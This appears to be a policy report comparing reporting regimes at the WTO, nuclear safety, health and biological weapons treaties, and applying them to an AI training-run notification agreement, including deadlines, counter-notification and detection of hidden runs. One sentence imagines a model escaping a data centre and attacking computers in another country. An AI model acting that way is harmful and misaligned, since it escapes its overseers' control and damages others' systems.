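The United States submitted nearly all of its reports on farm support but hardly any on changes to its services rules, though it had enough staff for both. This suggests that attention matters, possibly because competitors follow farm subsidies closely and complain when reports are missing, while few people look for a missing report on services. But the farm reports also have a standard table and a fixed period, whereas officials have to decide which changes to services rules are significant enough to report.

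It is harder to say how much penalties would help, because none of these regimes has tried serious ones. The increase in biological weapons reports shows that participation can improve without them, but at the WTO, expressions of concern have achieved little. The chair of the subsidies committee called submission rates chronically low in October 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025), and his successor expressed serious concern a year later.

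The new chair plans to ask governments why their notifications are late. If he publishes what he learns, it could help distinguish governments that have neglected to report from those that are unwilling to. A telephone call may be enough to get a forgotten report, but it probably won't persuade a government that has decided to keep the information secret.

### Which causes would matter for AI?

The largest training runs take place in very few countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters Epoch had identified, and China about 15%. If 100 countries joined an agreement and only the United States failed to report, 99% of the parties would have complied, but their reports might cover only a quarter of the relevant computing power. A secretariat should therefore publish both the share of parties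 that have reported and an estimate of the share of large clusters their reports cover.

Lack of staff would not be a good excuse for either country to miss a report, since one small office could check a few dozen short forms a year. Staff shortages would matter mainly for countries with no large training runs, whose reports would only state that they had none.

A lack of legal authority could be a bigger obstacle. The United States has more than enough officials, but unless a new law replaces the lapsed 2024 rule, they could be unable to get the information they need, as some officials are when preparing biological weapons reports. The EU already has a two-week notice rule and could file reports for all its member states, as it does at the WTO.

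A state's willingness to report would matter most. Large states often report, even on sensitive subjects. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has submitted its biological weapons report every year since 1989. China has also sent the WTO its 2025 subsidy notification, which the committee was still reviewing in October 2026. This record makes it less likely that China would file no reports at all on training runs.

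States that report regularly can still be dishonest. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange on biological weapons from its first year, 1987, while running a huge secret programme to develop them. A well-staffed government can produce a convincing report that leaves out the most important information. For the countries with the largest training runs, false or incomplete reports may therefore be a greater danger than missing ones.

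Domestic politics can also interrupt a good reporting record. The United States submitted its greenhouse gas inventory for many years, then stopped in 2025. An administration that regards AI reporting as a concession to foreigners could likewise stop sending AI reports, even if its officials had the forms ready.

The United Arab Emirates is another reason not to assume that a rich country with a large AI industry will report just because it can. It is building one of the largest AI data centre sites outside the United States and China, yet it is among the countries that have sent the WTO no subsidy notification for at least four cycles. It might take an AI agreement more seriously, particularly if its access to American chips depended on reporting.

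Late reports would be a more serious problem for AI than for trade. A subsidy often lasts for years, so a notification that arrives 16 months late may still describe a current programme. A month-long training run would have ended long before then, and its developer might already have released a more capable model. Even among parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, where participation is rising, only 67 of 189 met the 2025 deadline. If an AI agreement did no better, most notices due before a run might arrive after it started.

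## What happens when peers put written questions?

WTO members can question each other's subsidies in writing at any time, and the member questioned has to answer. But the rules set no deadline, and some questions about farm trade have gone unanswered for more than a decade. Agreements on nuclear safety set a deadline of about three months, and those on disease outbreaks set one of 24 hours.

### A WTO question from start to finish

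Suppose Australia gives grants to its steelmakers and Japan wants to know more about them. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Notification.** Australia describes the grants in its subsidy notification, and WTO staff circulate it.
2. **Written question.** Japan thinks the amounts look too small and asks how Australia calculated them.
3. **Written answer.** Australia replies in a separate document.
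4. **Follow-up.** If the answer leaves something out, Japan asks again.
5. **Committee meeting.** The subsidies committee discusses the notification, and may return to it at later meetings.

The steel grants are invented, but the WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024) for a meeting that October gives a real example. It lists questions from Japan and the United Kingdom as separate documents under Australia's notification, so delegates can see who has asked whom.

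Article 25.8 of the subsidies agreement lets a member ask about the nature and extent of any subsidy that another member grants, including one missing from its notification. It also lets a member ask why another member thought it didn't have to notify something.

Under Article 25.9, members must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner", with enough detail for others to judge whether they are following the agreement. A member that thinks it has not received the information can raise this in the committee. However, neither article sets a fixed deadline, so a government could take a year to reply and still claim that it had answered as quickly as possible.

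Reviews can therefore last years. In October 2026 the committee was still reviewing a 2019 notification from Russia and 2023 notifications from India and Kazakhstan, according to the WTO. A notification may arrive late, or one answer may lead to another question, so a long review doesn't prove that anyone refused to answer. The committee usually holds its regular meetings in spring and autumn, so an answer that misses one may wait six months to be discussed.

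### The attempt to set a deadline

The United States has been trying to add a deadline since 2012. *WTO改革提案* (陳, 2024), an article in a Taiwanese trade law bulletin, traces how the proposal changed.

| Version | Sponsors | Time for first answer | Time for follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | United States | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation |
| October 2020 | United States | 60 days | 30 days |
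| April 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | 90 days, where possible | 60 days |

The 2024 version would keep an unanswered question on the committee's agenda until the member that asked it received a reply. The 2020 version had a similar rule, according to *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist*, an article by IISD, a sustainable development research institute.

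The committee does not appear to have adopted any version. The WTO (2026) programme for a November workshop on subsidy notifications still lists "Proposals on increased transparency" among the committee's recent discussions, 14 years after the first draft.

In 2024 陳 thought adoption had become much more likely, partly because the sponsors said almost all members already followed the proposed practice. But the proposal has stalled, perhaps because the guidelines would most affect the few members that do not answer. WTO committees decide by consensus, so any one of those members could block them.

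It is unclear which members objected or why. One likely reason is lack of staff, since the sponsors acknowledged that some members find it difficult to answer questions. Extending the first deadline from 60 to 90 days and adding "where possible" look like attempts to address that concern.

Another possible reason is that answers, like notifications, can help a competitor build a case. USTR and Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025) names the WTO agreement and US countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs on subsidised imports, as the US government's principal tools against foreign subsidies. A full answer to an American question could therefore help the US justify a tariff. A government asked about a training run might similarly worry that its answer would help a rival decide which chips to stop exporting.

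Poor relations between the members can't have helped. Kanth (2024), in *G7 countries target China over subsidies, overcapacity at WTO*, describes a committee meeting 12 days after the 2024 proposal. The United States and its allies wanted to discuss "overcapacity", meaning the capacity to make far more than the market needs. China apparently warned that it would block the agenda if they used the word. If the members can't agree on the title of an agenda item, they will struggle to agree on a rule that some may see as aimed at them.

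Even a soft deadline would have been useful. The present wording sets no date after which an answer is late, so WTO staff cannot publish a rate of late answers as they do for late notifications.

### Who leaves questions unanswered?

Two recent lists give very different impressions of who fails to answer. WTO staff compiled one for the committee on agriculture, which has its own question procedure. *India Under WTO Lens Over Queries on Farm Trade, Sops* (Kumar, 2025) reports that list's main figures. The United States compiled the other, which is attached to a Goods Council agenda published by the WTO.

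| | Farm-trade list, September 2025 | US list, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by | WTO staff | United States |
| Subject | Farm trade and support | Laws on anti-dumping duties, anti-subsidy duties and emergency import limits |
| Unanswered | 186 questions from 2013 to 2023, and 51 from 2024 | Four documents, each of which may contain several questions |
| Members | India 30, China 20, Pakistan 5, Bangladesh 2, and others | Liberia 2, Solomon Islands 1, St Kitts and Nevis 1 |
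| Oldest | 2013 | 4 April 2018 |

India had the longest list of unanswered farm questions, but most of the questions were for other countries. If the figures for India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh are all part of the total of 237, they account for 57 questions, or 24%. The other 180 would then have to be spread over at least seven members, because none had as many as India.

A count of unanswered questions is also hard to interpret without the total number asked. Thirty unanswered questions would be a good record out of 1,000 but a terrible one out of 40. India probably receives more questions than most members because it runs large farm programmes that other exporters watch closely.

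The US list may make the problem look more confined to small, poor countries than it is, because the United States chose which cases to include, and a government has little reason to list questions that it or its friends have left unanswered. One document sent to Liberia had gone unanswered for more than eight years, and the one sent to the Solomon Islands for 18 months.

Countries facing such complaints reply that the EU and the United States have also left questions unanswered. Another WTO subsidies committee agenda supports this in the EU's case. Its "outstanding written follow-up questions" include some from Russia to the EU, as well as some from the United States to Ghana. The secretariat of an AI agreement should therefore keep one list of every unanswered question, including those sent to the most powerful parties.

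### When has a question been answered?

Governments can also disagree about whether a question has been answered. Krishi Jagran's *India Criticized at WTO for ‘Not Answering Questions’ on MSP Subsidies* describes complaints by the United States, the EU, Thailand and others that India was avoiding questions about the crops it buys from farmers at guaranteed prices and stores as food reserves. India insisted that it had given the best explanations it could from the information available.

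At a 2026 meeting, India defended its farm policies again and said its critics' findings relied on disputed data. SUFE's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support, impact of El Nino and Middle East*, a Shanghai university's copy of a WTO news item, adds that the committee's chair urged members to reply on time because several answers were outstanding. The WTO keeps the farm questions and replies in one database, so readers can compare them and judge whether India has answered.

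Somebody still has to decide when to take a question off the list. The WTO's Goods Council recently faced the same problem with trade concerns, which are complaints by one member about another's trade rules. According to the WTO, only the member that raised a concern can now classify it as resolved. Of 241 concerns raised between 1995 and May 2026, members have reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partly resolved. The other 156 include unresolved concerns and cases where the complaining member never gave an update.

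This rule stops a government from closing a question by sending a useless reply, but it allows a hostile questioner to keep one open forever. A fairer record would show the date of each answer and, separately, whether the questioner accepted it. If the questioner said nothing within 60 days, the secretariat could mark the question as closed.

### Nuclear safety: answers before a meeting

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has a better timetable than the WTO's subsidies agreement. It came into force in 1996, covers civil nuclear power plants on land and has more than 90 parties. Like the subsidies agreement, it relies on reports and questions, and it has no inspectors of its own. Roughly every three years, each party writes a national report on how it keeps its plants safe. Other parties send written questions, and then all of them meet in Vienna to discuss the reports in groups.

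Reports are due about seven and a half months before the meeting, questions four months before and answers one month before. For the tenth review meeting, scheduled for April 2026, reports were due in late August 2025, questions in mid-December and answers in mid-March. Governments therefore had about three months to answer, and they knew the deadline long before they saw the questions.

Officials have a strong reason to answer on time because they have to present their report at the meeting to foreign experts who have read the questions and will notice any gaps. Each question also lists the article of the convention and the part of the national report that it concerns, so an official can send a question about emergency generators straight to the engineer who knows about them.

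Written exchanges can also continue when a meeting is postponed. The parties had already exchanged questions and answers about their reports when the pandemic forced them to postpone the meeting planned for March 2020. They discussed those reports together with the next set in March 2023. The discussions are confidential, but some countries, including Canada and the United States, have published their written answers.

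This procedure has an advantage over one for AI, because governments want each other's reactors to be safe. An accident at one country's reactor can spread radiation to its neighbours and turn voters everywhere against nuclear power. Governments may be much less keen to help a rival understand their largest training runs.

Good answers also do not guarantee safety. Japan went through four rounds of review before the 2011 disaster, and the Fukushima plant still lacked adequate protection against a large tsunami. Reviewers can miss the most important problem if nobody asks about it, or if they accept a reassuring answer they can't check.

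A three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, but the fixed dates could work on a shorter cycle, such as two meetings a year with answers due a month before each.

### Disease outbreaks: an answer within 24 hours

The International Health Regulations set a much tighter deadline. When the World Health Organization (WHO) learns from the press or another unofficial source about a possible international health emergency, it asks the country concerned to verify the report. The country has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever information it has. The country must also have an office that WHO can reach at any time.

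This deadline is realistic because it does not require a complete answer. A health ministry that needs weeks to identify a disease can still confirm that it has received the request and report that 12 people are in hospital, so WHO at least knows that somebody is working on the problem.

Governments do not always meet the deadline. WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, asked again the next day and received information on 3 January. In September 2019 it asked Tanzania several times about suspected Ebola cases. Tanzania said it had no Ebola but did not provide the details WHO wanted, and WHO eventually said publicly that it had not received them.

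China responded faster in November 2023, when WHO asked about a rise in pneumonia among children in the north of the country. Chinese officials discussed the data with WHO the next day. So a large government can answer an awkward question within a day or two, but we can't tell from a few well-known cases how often countries answer on time.

A fast answer may still leave out what others most need to know. China's January 2020 reply reported 44 cases but did not establish whether the disease could spread between people. Even a government that wanted to share everything would have found that hard to establish so early.

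The request comes from WHO instead of a rival government, which may make it easier to answer. China might be more willing to answer a question about a training run from an international secretariat than the same question from the United States. An AI secretariat could pass on questions without naming the party that asked. But this would conflict with putting questions on the record, and the recipient could often guess who had asked.

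### How quickly should parties answer questions about training runs?

The right deadline depends on how long a training run takes. The table below assumes that one party gives notice 30 days before a 100-day run, and that another party sends a question two weeks after the notice, then takes two weeks to read the answer and send a follow-up. The 30-day and seven-day deadlines come from the US reporting rule proposed in 2024, which applied to companies.

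| Time for first answer and follow-up | First answer arrives | Follow-up answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 7 days (US draft rule for companies) | Day 14 of training | Day 35 of training |
| 60 and 30 days (WTO proposal of 2020) | Day 44 of training | Day 88 of training |
| 90 and 60 days (WTO proposal of 2024) | Day 74 of training | 48 days after training ends |

The 2024 WTO deadlines would be too slow for most purposes, because the questioner would not get the second answer until the developer had finished the model and perhaps released it. With a 14-day deadline, the first answer would arrive two days before training began. That seems a reasonable target for simple questions about a planned run, such as where it will take place or how the developer estimated its compute.

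The deadline for developers to answer questions has to be shorter than the one for governments. If a government must answer its peers in 14 days but the developer has 30 days to answer the government, the government will miss its deadline whenever it has to ask the developer for something new. National law could give developers seven days to answer questions from abroad, which would leave officials a week to check the answer and remove trade secrets.

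Some questions will take longer to answer. For example, a party that asks for the results of safety tests may have to wait until the developer has done them. The government could then send a short reply within the 14 days, with a date for the full answer. If it missed that date, the secretariat would count the answer as late.

Urgent questions need a shorter deadline than routine ones. If a model escaped from a data centre in one country and started attacking computers in another, the second country's government could reasonably expect the first to acknowledge its question within 24 hours and share whatever it knew. Using the same deadline for routine questions would mostly produce hurried and empty answers.

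### What makes a question answerable?

A question should ask for a specific fact that the other government has or can get. According to Kanth, at the 2024 meeting China asked the United States and the EU whether their "massive subsidies" would contribute to overcapacity if the market for new energy products was already oversupplied. China was making an argument rather than requesting a fact, so any honest answer would have been another argument.

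The AI equivalent would be "Is your government racing to build dangerous models?" A government could answer that with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. It would be harder to give a vague answer to "Your notice gave a range of 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this run. Did the completed run stay within it?" Each question should identify the notification and the field it concerns, as questions under the nuclear convention do. A question about a missing notification should name the model or site and explain why the questioner thinks a run took place.

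A truthful answer to a narrow question can still be misleading. For example, a government could accurately answer "yes" when asked whether a completed run stayed within its range, even if the developer then used much more compute on reinforcement learning. Follow-up questions are the main protection against this, so their deadline matters as much as the deadline for the original questions.

Each party should name an official to receive questions, and a deputy for when that person is away. The secretariat should test the contact details twice a year, since staff leave and email addresses stop working. Without these tests, it could take eight years to discover that a question went to somebody who had left. The official also needs the legal power to get answers from developers and other ministries, which many officials who prepare biological weapons reports lack.

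Without **a limit on the number of questions**, one party could overwhelm another. Suppose a country reports 20 runs a year and 30 other parties each send ten questions about every run. Its officials would have to answer 6,000 questions a year, or about 24 every working day. A limit of three questions per party for each run would reduce this to 1,800. If the secretariat also merged duplicate questions, leaving perhaps ten for each run, the total would fall to 200.

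The limit on questions should count each request for a separate fact, or parties will pack a dozen requests into one long question. Follow-ups should not count, because a government could then use up its rival's allowance by sending poor answers. Questions about runs that nobody reported also need a separate allowance, since there is no notification to count them against.

**Governments need a way to decline questions.** Some questions will ask for information that a government has good reason to keep secret. At the 2024 committee meeting, China complained about an EU investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars. The EU suggested that it could not discuss the details because they included confidential information from the investigation, so China learned little but knew why. Liberia's silence since 2018, by contrast, could mean that it objected to the question, lacked the staff to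 answer or never saw it.

An AI agreement could record four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | What the record shows | WTO example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Date of the answer | Australia's replies, in the invented steel case |
| Answered but disputed | The answer and the questioner's objection | India on its farm support |
| Declined | The reason, and any part of the question that the party did answer | The EU on its electric car investigation |
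| No answer | Number of days late | Liberia on its emergency import limits |

Governments that decline to answer a question should have to choose a reason from a short list, which could include national security, trade secrets, a criminal investigation or a risk that the answer would help someone build a weapon. They should also have to answer any part of the question that the reason does not cover.

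A government could abuse the option to decline by replying "national security" to every question, and all its replies would still be on time. The secretariat should therefore publish how many questions each party declined and for which reasons. If one party declined 5% of its questions and another declined 80%, the others would know which was using the procedure to share information, though they still wouldn't know what the second was withholding.

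## How could a missing or false report be discovered?

A government that leaves a training run out of its reports is unlikely to admit it when another government asks. Other governments then have to find evidence themselves, and they need a way to put it on record. Several WTO agreements provide one, called counter-notification or reverse notification, which lets a member file a notification about a measure that another member should have reported.

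### Which WTO agreements allow it?

Under Article 25.10 of the subsidies agreement, a member that thinks another has failed to report a subsidy first raises the matter with that member. If the other member still doesn't report the subsidy promptly, the first may bring it to the subsidies committee. The article doesn't define "promptly", and no automatic consequence follows a referral to the committee. The committee can discuss the subsidy, but the accused member can stay silent.

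Kwa and Lunenborg compared the rules in the main WTO agreements.

| Subject | Can members counter-notify? | Must they approach the other member first? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Yes | Yes |
| State trading enterprises (companies with special trading rights) | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Yes | No |
| Emergency import limits | Yes | No |
| Bans, quotas and similar restrictions | Yes | No |
| Services | Yes | No |
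| Anti-dumping duties | No | |
| Food safety, animal and plant health | No | |
| Technical standards | No | |
| Investment measures | No | |
| Customs procedures (trade facilitation) | No | |
| Intellectual property | No | |

Their list leaves out import licensing, where members can also counter-notify, according to a clause in Law Insider's *Reverse Notification Sample Clauses*. Under the food safety agreement, a member can complain in the committee about a measure that another member hasn't reported, but it can't file the missing notification for that member.

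In 2018 the United States and its allies proposed encouraging counter-notifications under all the main agreements on goods. Kwa and Lunenborg objected that a member could hardly act "on behalf" of another without intruding on its sovereign decisions. They also criticized the proposal for not requiring a member to contact the other first.

The second objection is stronger. A counter-notification only records one government's claim about another, so the accused government still makes its own decisions. But a private warning takes little effort and gives an honest government a chance to correct a mistake. For example, the government could use the time to call a company that never told it about a training run.

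### The two-month rule

The WTO's toughest version covers quantitative restrictions. Besides bans and quotas, these include many licensing requirements, as WTO's *How to notify Quantitative Restrictions (QR)* explains. Under a decision that members adopted in mid-2012, the procedure works as follows:

1. A member fills in the form that the other member should have used. It names that member and gives whatever details it knows.
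2. The WTO circulates the form, and the notification automatically goes on the agenda of the Committee on Market Access.
3. The accused member has two months from the date of circulation to comment in writing on whether the restriction is in force and to correct any details.
4. If it doesn't comment in time, the Secretariat enters the accuser's information in the WTO's public database.

The fourth step gives an accused member a reason to reply even if it doesn't want to be open, because a rival can write the entry if it stays silent. Without this step, the member could ignore the accusation and leave a gap in the record, which may be what it wants.

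However, the rule only applies when a member doesn't reply. If a member replies that the restriction doesn't exist, the decision has no procedure for working out who is right.

It is unclear how well the rule works in practice. By 19 May 2015, almost three years after the decision, the WTO had received no reverse notifications of restrictions, according to its *Quantitative Restrictions* (2015). Only 27 members had notified their own restrictions, so there was plenty for others to report. One likely reason nobody did is that a government whose exporters face a foreign ban wants the ban lifted, and an entry in a database doesn't achieve that. The government may also fear that the other member will retaliate by reporting restrictions that the government itself hasn't disclosed.

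An AI agreement could copy the two-month rule with a shorter period, because a 29-day training run would end before the two months were up. The 14 days suggested earlier for answering simple questions would be more useful.

Governments could abuse such a rule to extract secrets. Suppose a government suspects that a rival is conducting a run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and files a counter-notification claiming 5 × 10²⁶. The rival must either let the exaggerated figure into the database or reveal something closer to the truth. Letting the rival reply with a broad compute range, as on the ordinary form, would limit how much it reveals.

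The rule could also lead the database to list a training run that never took place, just because a small ministry missed an email. Each entry should therefore name the accuser, carry the label "unconfirmed" and remain open to correction. The accuser should also have to state what kind of evidence it has, or a hostile government could file dozens of guesses and wait to see which ones its rival denied.

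### What happened when the United States tried it

On 6 October 2011 the United States filed counter-notifications with the WTO covering nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones. American officials had come across many of these programmes in their own investigations of subsidised imports and in three earlier WTO disputes with China, according to *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2011).

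By then, China had notified its subsidies only once in almost ten years as a member. According to the United States (2011), India had recently sent its first notification since 2001, and it listed just three export subsidy programmes for 2003 to 2009.

The United States filed a third counter-notification against China, covering subsidies for "strategic and emerging industries", while China had still not reported hundreds of programmes from the earlier ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2016). It filed a fourth, on fishing subsidies, in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017).

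China did report more over the following years. The table gives the American assessment by USTR and Commerce, who are hardly neutral.

| China's notification | Years covered | What it contained, in the American view |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | No provincial or local subsidies |
| Late 2011 | 2005–2008 | No provincial or local subsidies |
| October 2015 | 2009–2014 | No provincial or local subsidies |
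| July 2016 | 2001–2014 | First provincial and local programmes, many of which had already ended |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | National and local programmes together, but many minor ones |
| July 2019 | 2017–2018 | About 500 programmes, with at least two from every province |
| July 2023 | Not stated | Over 150 programmes, mostly social welfare or others that China did not have to report |

By 6 October 2011, China had notified only once, so its second notification must have arrived within 12 weeks of the first American filing. That timing suggests the filing helped, but China may already have been preparing the notification.

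Other kinds of pressure probably mattered too. China's July 2016 notification covered many programmes that the United States had first raised in WTO disputes, where China risked losing a case. China sent its 2018 notification the day before the WTO reviewed its trade policy, which suggests that an awkward meeting on a fixed date can prompt a report.

It is harder to judge the effect on India, because it is unclear whether India ever reported the 50 programmes.

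In May 2018 the United States also used a counter-notification to challenge India's report that its support for wheat and rice was within its limit of 10% of the value of production. The United States calculated that the support exceeded 60% for wheat and 70% for rice. Much of the difference arose because the United States counted the whole crop, while India counted only the grain its government bought. Governments could disagree about a training run in the same way. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the compute estimate can differ by a factor of 18 depending on which parameters one counts.

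In December 2025 USTR told other WTO members that the American efforts, including counter-notifications, were "band-aids on a gushing wound". It said years of monitoring in WTO committees had made "no discernible impact" on certain members' lack of transparency.

That is a slight overstatement. Earlier the same year, USTR and Commerce had called China's 2019 notification a minor step forward. Emphasising failure would have supported the December paper's argument that the WTO couldn't fix these problems. But according to the American account, China's reports still left out much of its support for industries such as steel, aluminium and semiconductors. Twelve years after the first filing, China reported far fewer programmes than in 2019.

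Counter-notifications can still inform other governments when the accused government does nothing. The United States has analysts who read Mandarin and officials in China who check their findings. Few other countries could have compiled its list of 200 Chinese subsidies, but all of them could read it. An AI agreement would probably also depend on a few well-equipped governments, which would investigate their rivals more eagerly than their friends.

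### The Soviet Union's false reports

Counter-notification is much less effective against a government that reports on time and lies. The Soviet Union did so under the Biological Weapons Convention.

In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States to present that explanation in detail. Some American scientists found it plausible.

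By then the parties to the convention had begun exchanging annual reports. The Soviet Union described its laboratories' work as civilian or defensive in its reports, while Biopreparat, an agency that officially made medicines and vaccines, was developing plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Moscow. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious, but Soviet officials continued to deny everything.

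Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia's report for the convention that year described an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992, though American and British officials thought the account incomplete.

Outside scientists could now investigate Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson and colleagues interviewed families and compared the victims' locations with old wind records. In 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Disproving the false answer about the accident had taken 15 years, even though people had died and foreign governments had been suspicious from the start.

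A secret training run might leave no victims to draw attention to it, but it would need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which other governments might notice.

### What could other governments learn about a hidden training run?

**Satellite images** can show that a large data centre exists, when construction began and roughly how big it is. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity partly by counting the cooling units visible from above, then checks the estimate against building permits and company statements. Its public database of the largest sites covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. Governments have better satellites and more analysts, so they can presumably find more. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data centre or what those chips are training.

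Size also matters. In the table, each chip from the earlier examples is assumed to use about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| Chips | Electricity needed | Time to pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2 megawatts | 6 months |
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 14.5 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 7 hours |

The largest site would need about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces and would be very hard to hide. The 20,000-chip site would look much like any other commercial data centre, and the 1,600 chips could fit inside an ordinary building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed for a given run will keep falling.

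**Electricity use** can reveal a little about what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use swings up and down. Power use tends to be smoother when the chips are serving many separate users. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described the swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). They want to reduce the swings, which can damage the power grid, so this clue may become less useful even if nobody is trying to hide anything. A government would also struggle to get such detailed data from another country's grid.

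Most large developers could conduct an undeclared run in a publicly known data centre, so they wouldn't need a secret one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Roughly $2 billion went on serving users. Only a minority of the rest paid for the final training runs of models it released, and most of what remained went on experiments and other research. A rival that knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had still couldn't have worked out the size of its largest run.

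**Chip sales** show how much computing power a company or country could have. Few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the sales records are fairly concentrated. They become less reliable as chips are resold, rented out or smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate is 140,000, enough for seven of the 20,000-chip clusters in the table. China also makes its own chips, and foreign governments cannot easily check those sales.

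**Cloud providers' records** are more useful because they connect chips to a customer and a period. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, the provider knows that a run on them can't have used much more than 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at normal efficiency. But the customer might have used the chips for hundreds of small experiments, and providers don't normally inspect customers' code or data. The customer may also be acting for somebody else. These records would help the provider's government most, since foreign governments have no right to see them. They don't exist for developers that use their own data centres.

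**A published model** at least proves that somebody trained it, and outsiders can check its developer's claims for consistency. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reasonably close to the earlier estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Many people still doubted DeepSeek's account. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Even if he was right, this would not have disproved the figure for V3, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. The arithmetic does not prove that DeepSeek told the truth either, since a company that carefully falsified its report would make the numbers match.

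Without any figures from the developer, outsiders have to guess how much compute a model used from its abilities. That is a weak basis for an accusation, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with much less compute. Outsiders also can't examine a model that its developer never releases.

**Whistleblowers** can say what the chips were used for, which the other kinds of evidence rarely reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways to check compliance. An engineer could name the model, give its size and say who ordered the company not to report it. But a single engineer may be mistaken, hold a grudge or know about only part of a project, so other governments would want documents or a second witness.

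The law currently gives such a person limited help. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025, and California's SB 53 protects some employees, mainly those who work on serious safety risks. Neither gives an engineer the right to tell a foreign government about an undeclared run, and doing so could count as spying. In a dictatorship, even reporting it at home might be dangerous. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

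A government may also keep inside information secret to protect its source. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately at first and didn't publish what Pasechnik had told them. A rule requiring accusers to publish all their evidence would therefore discourage some of the best-supported accusations. It would be better to let a government say that it has confidential evidence, and let others decide how much to trust that claim.

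Several kinds of evidence together are more convincing than any one of them. Suppose satellite images show a new 140-megawatt data centre, sales records suggest that its owner bought 100,000 chips, and the owner has reported no training run there for a year. The owner may be using the chips only to serve customers. But if the owner then releases a model that appears to have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train, other governments have good grounds for asking where the training took place.

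They would still have too little evidence to complete a notification of the run. Under a two-month rule like the WTO's, the public entry should contain only what the evidence supports, which is that a site has about 100,000 chips and no reported training. Recording an "undeclared run" should require evidence of the run itself, such as internal documents, a cloud provider's records, or findings from an inspection if the parties ever agree to allow one.

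## What gets persistent non-reporters to report?

Governments that had not reported for years have started to do so when somebody paid for the staff, when a review was about to go ahead without them, or when foreign banks grew wary of them. WTO members spent years discussing penalties for late reporters but never agreed on any. Most of the successes involved small or middle-sized countries, but the most important reports on training runs would come from the United States and China.

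### When does silence pay?

A developer that cares only about money will report a training run if

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of €600 million. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine for not reporting is at most €60 million, or about 26 hours of turnover. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a much weaker threat.

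| Chance of being caught | Expected cost, EU maximum | Expected cost, California maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €6 million | $10,000 |
| 10% | €60 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | €300 million | $500,000 |

Filling in a form costs far less than €60 million. The larger cost comes afterwards, because rivals may learn about the project and the notice may bring expensive safety duties. If a developer expects to lose €200 million by reporting, a €600 million fine will persuade it to report only if the chance of being caught is above one in three.

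Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of detection have the same effect in this formula. In practice, better detection is probably more convincing, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The risk of being caught also grows with each hidden run, so a developer that hides four runs a year, with a 10% risk each time, has a 34% chance of being caught at least once that year.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain the case for charging people less if they report themselves. Suppose a developer has missed its deadline and expects staying silent to cost it €60 million. If the regulator charges €55 million to developers that come forward, the developer saves €5 million by confessing. The two amounts are so close that breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, and the regulator no longer has to search for developers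 that confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that confessing replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

The discount developers get on their fine for coming forward has to match the real chance of being caught. If developers put that chance at 2%, staying silent has an expected cost of €12 million, and none will pay €55 million to report. If the chance is zero, even a full pardon gives them no reason to report. The discount should also end as soon as an official asks about the run, or developers will wait to be asked.

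Regulators already reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions. The European Commission gives full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward with good enough evidence, so each member has a reason to hurry. An AI law could create a similar race between a developer and the company that rents it chips by making both liable for a missing notice and letting off whichever reports first.

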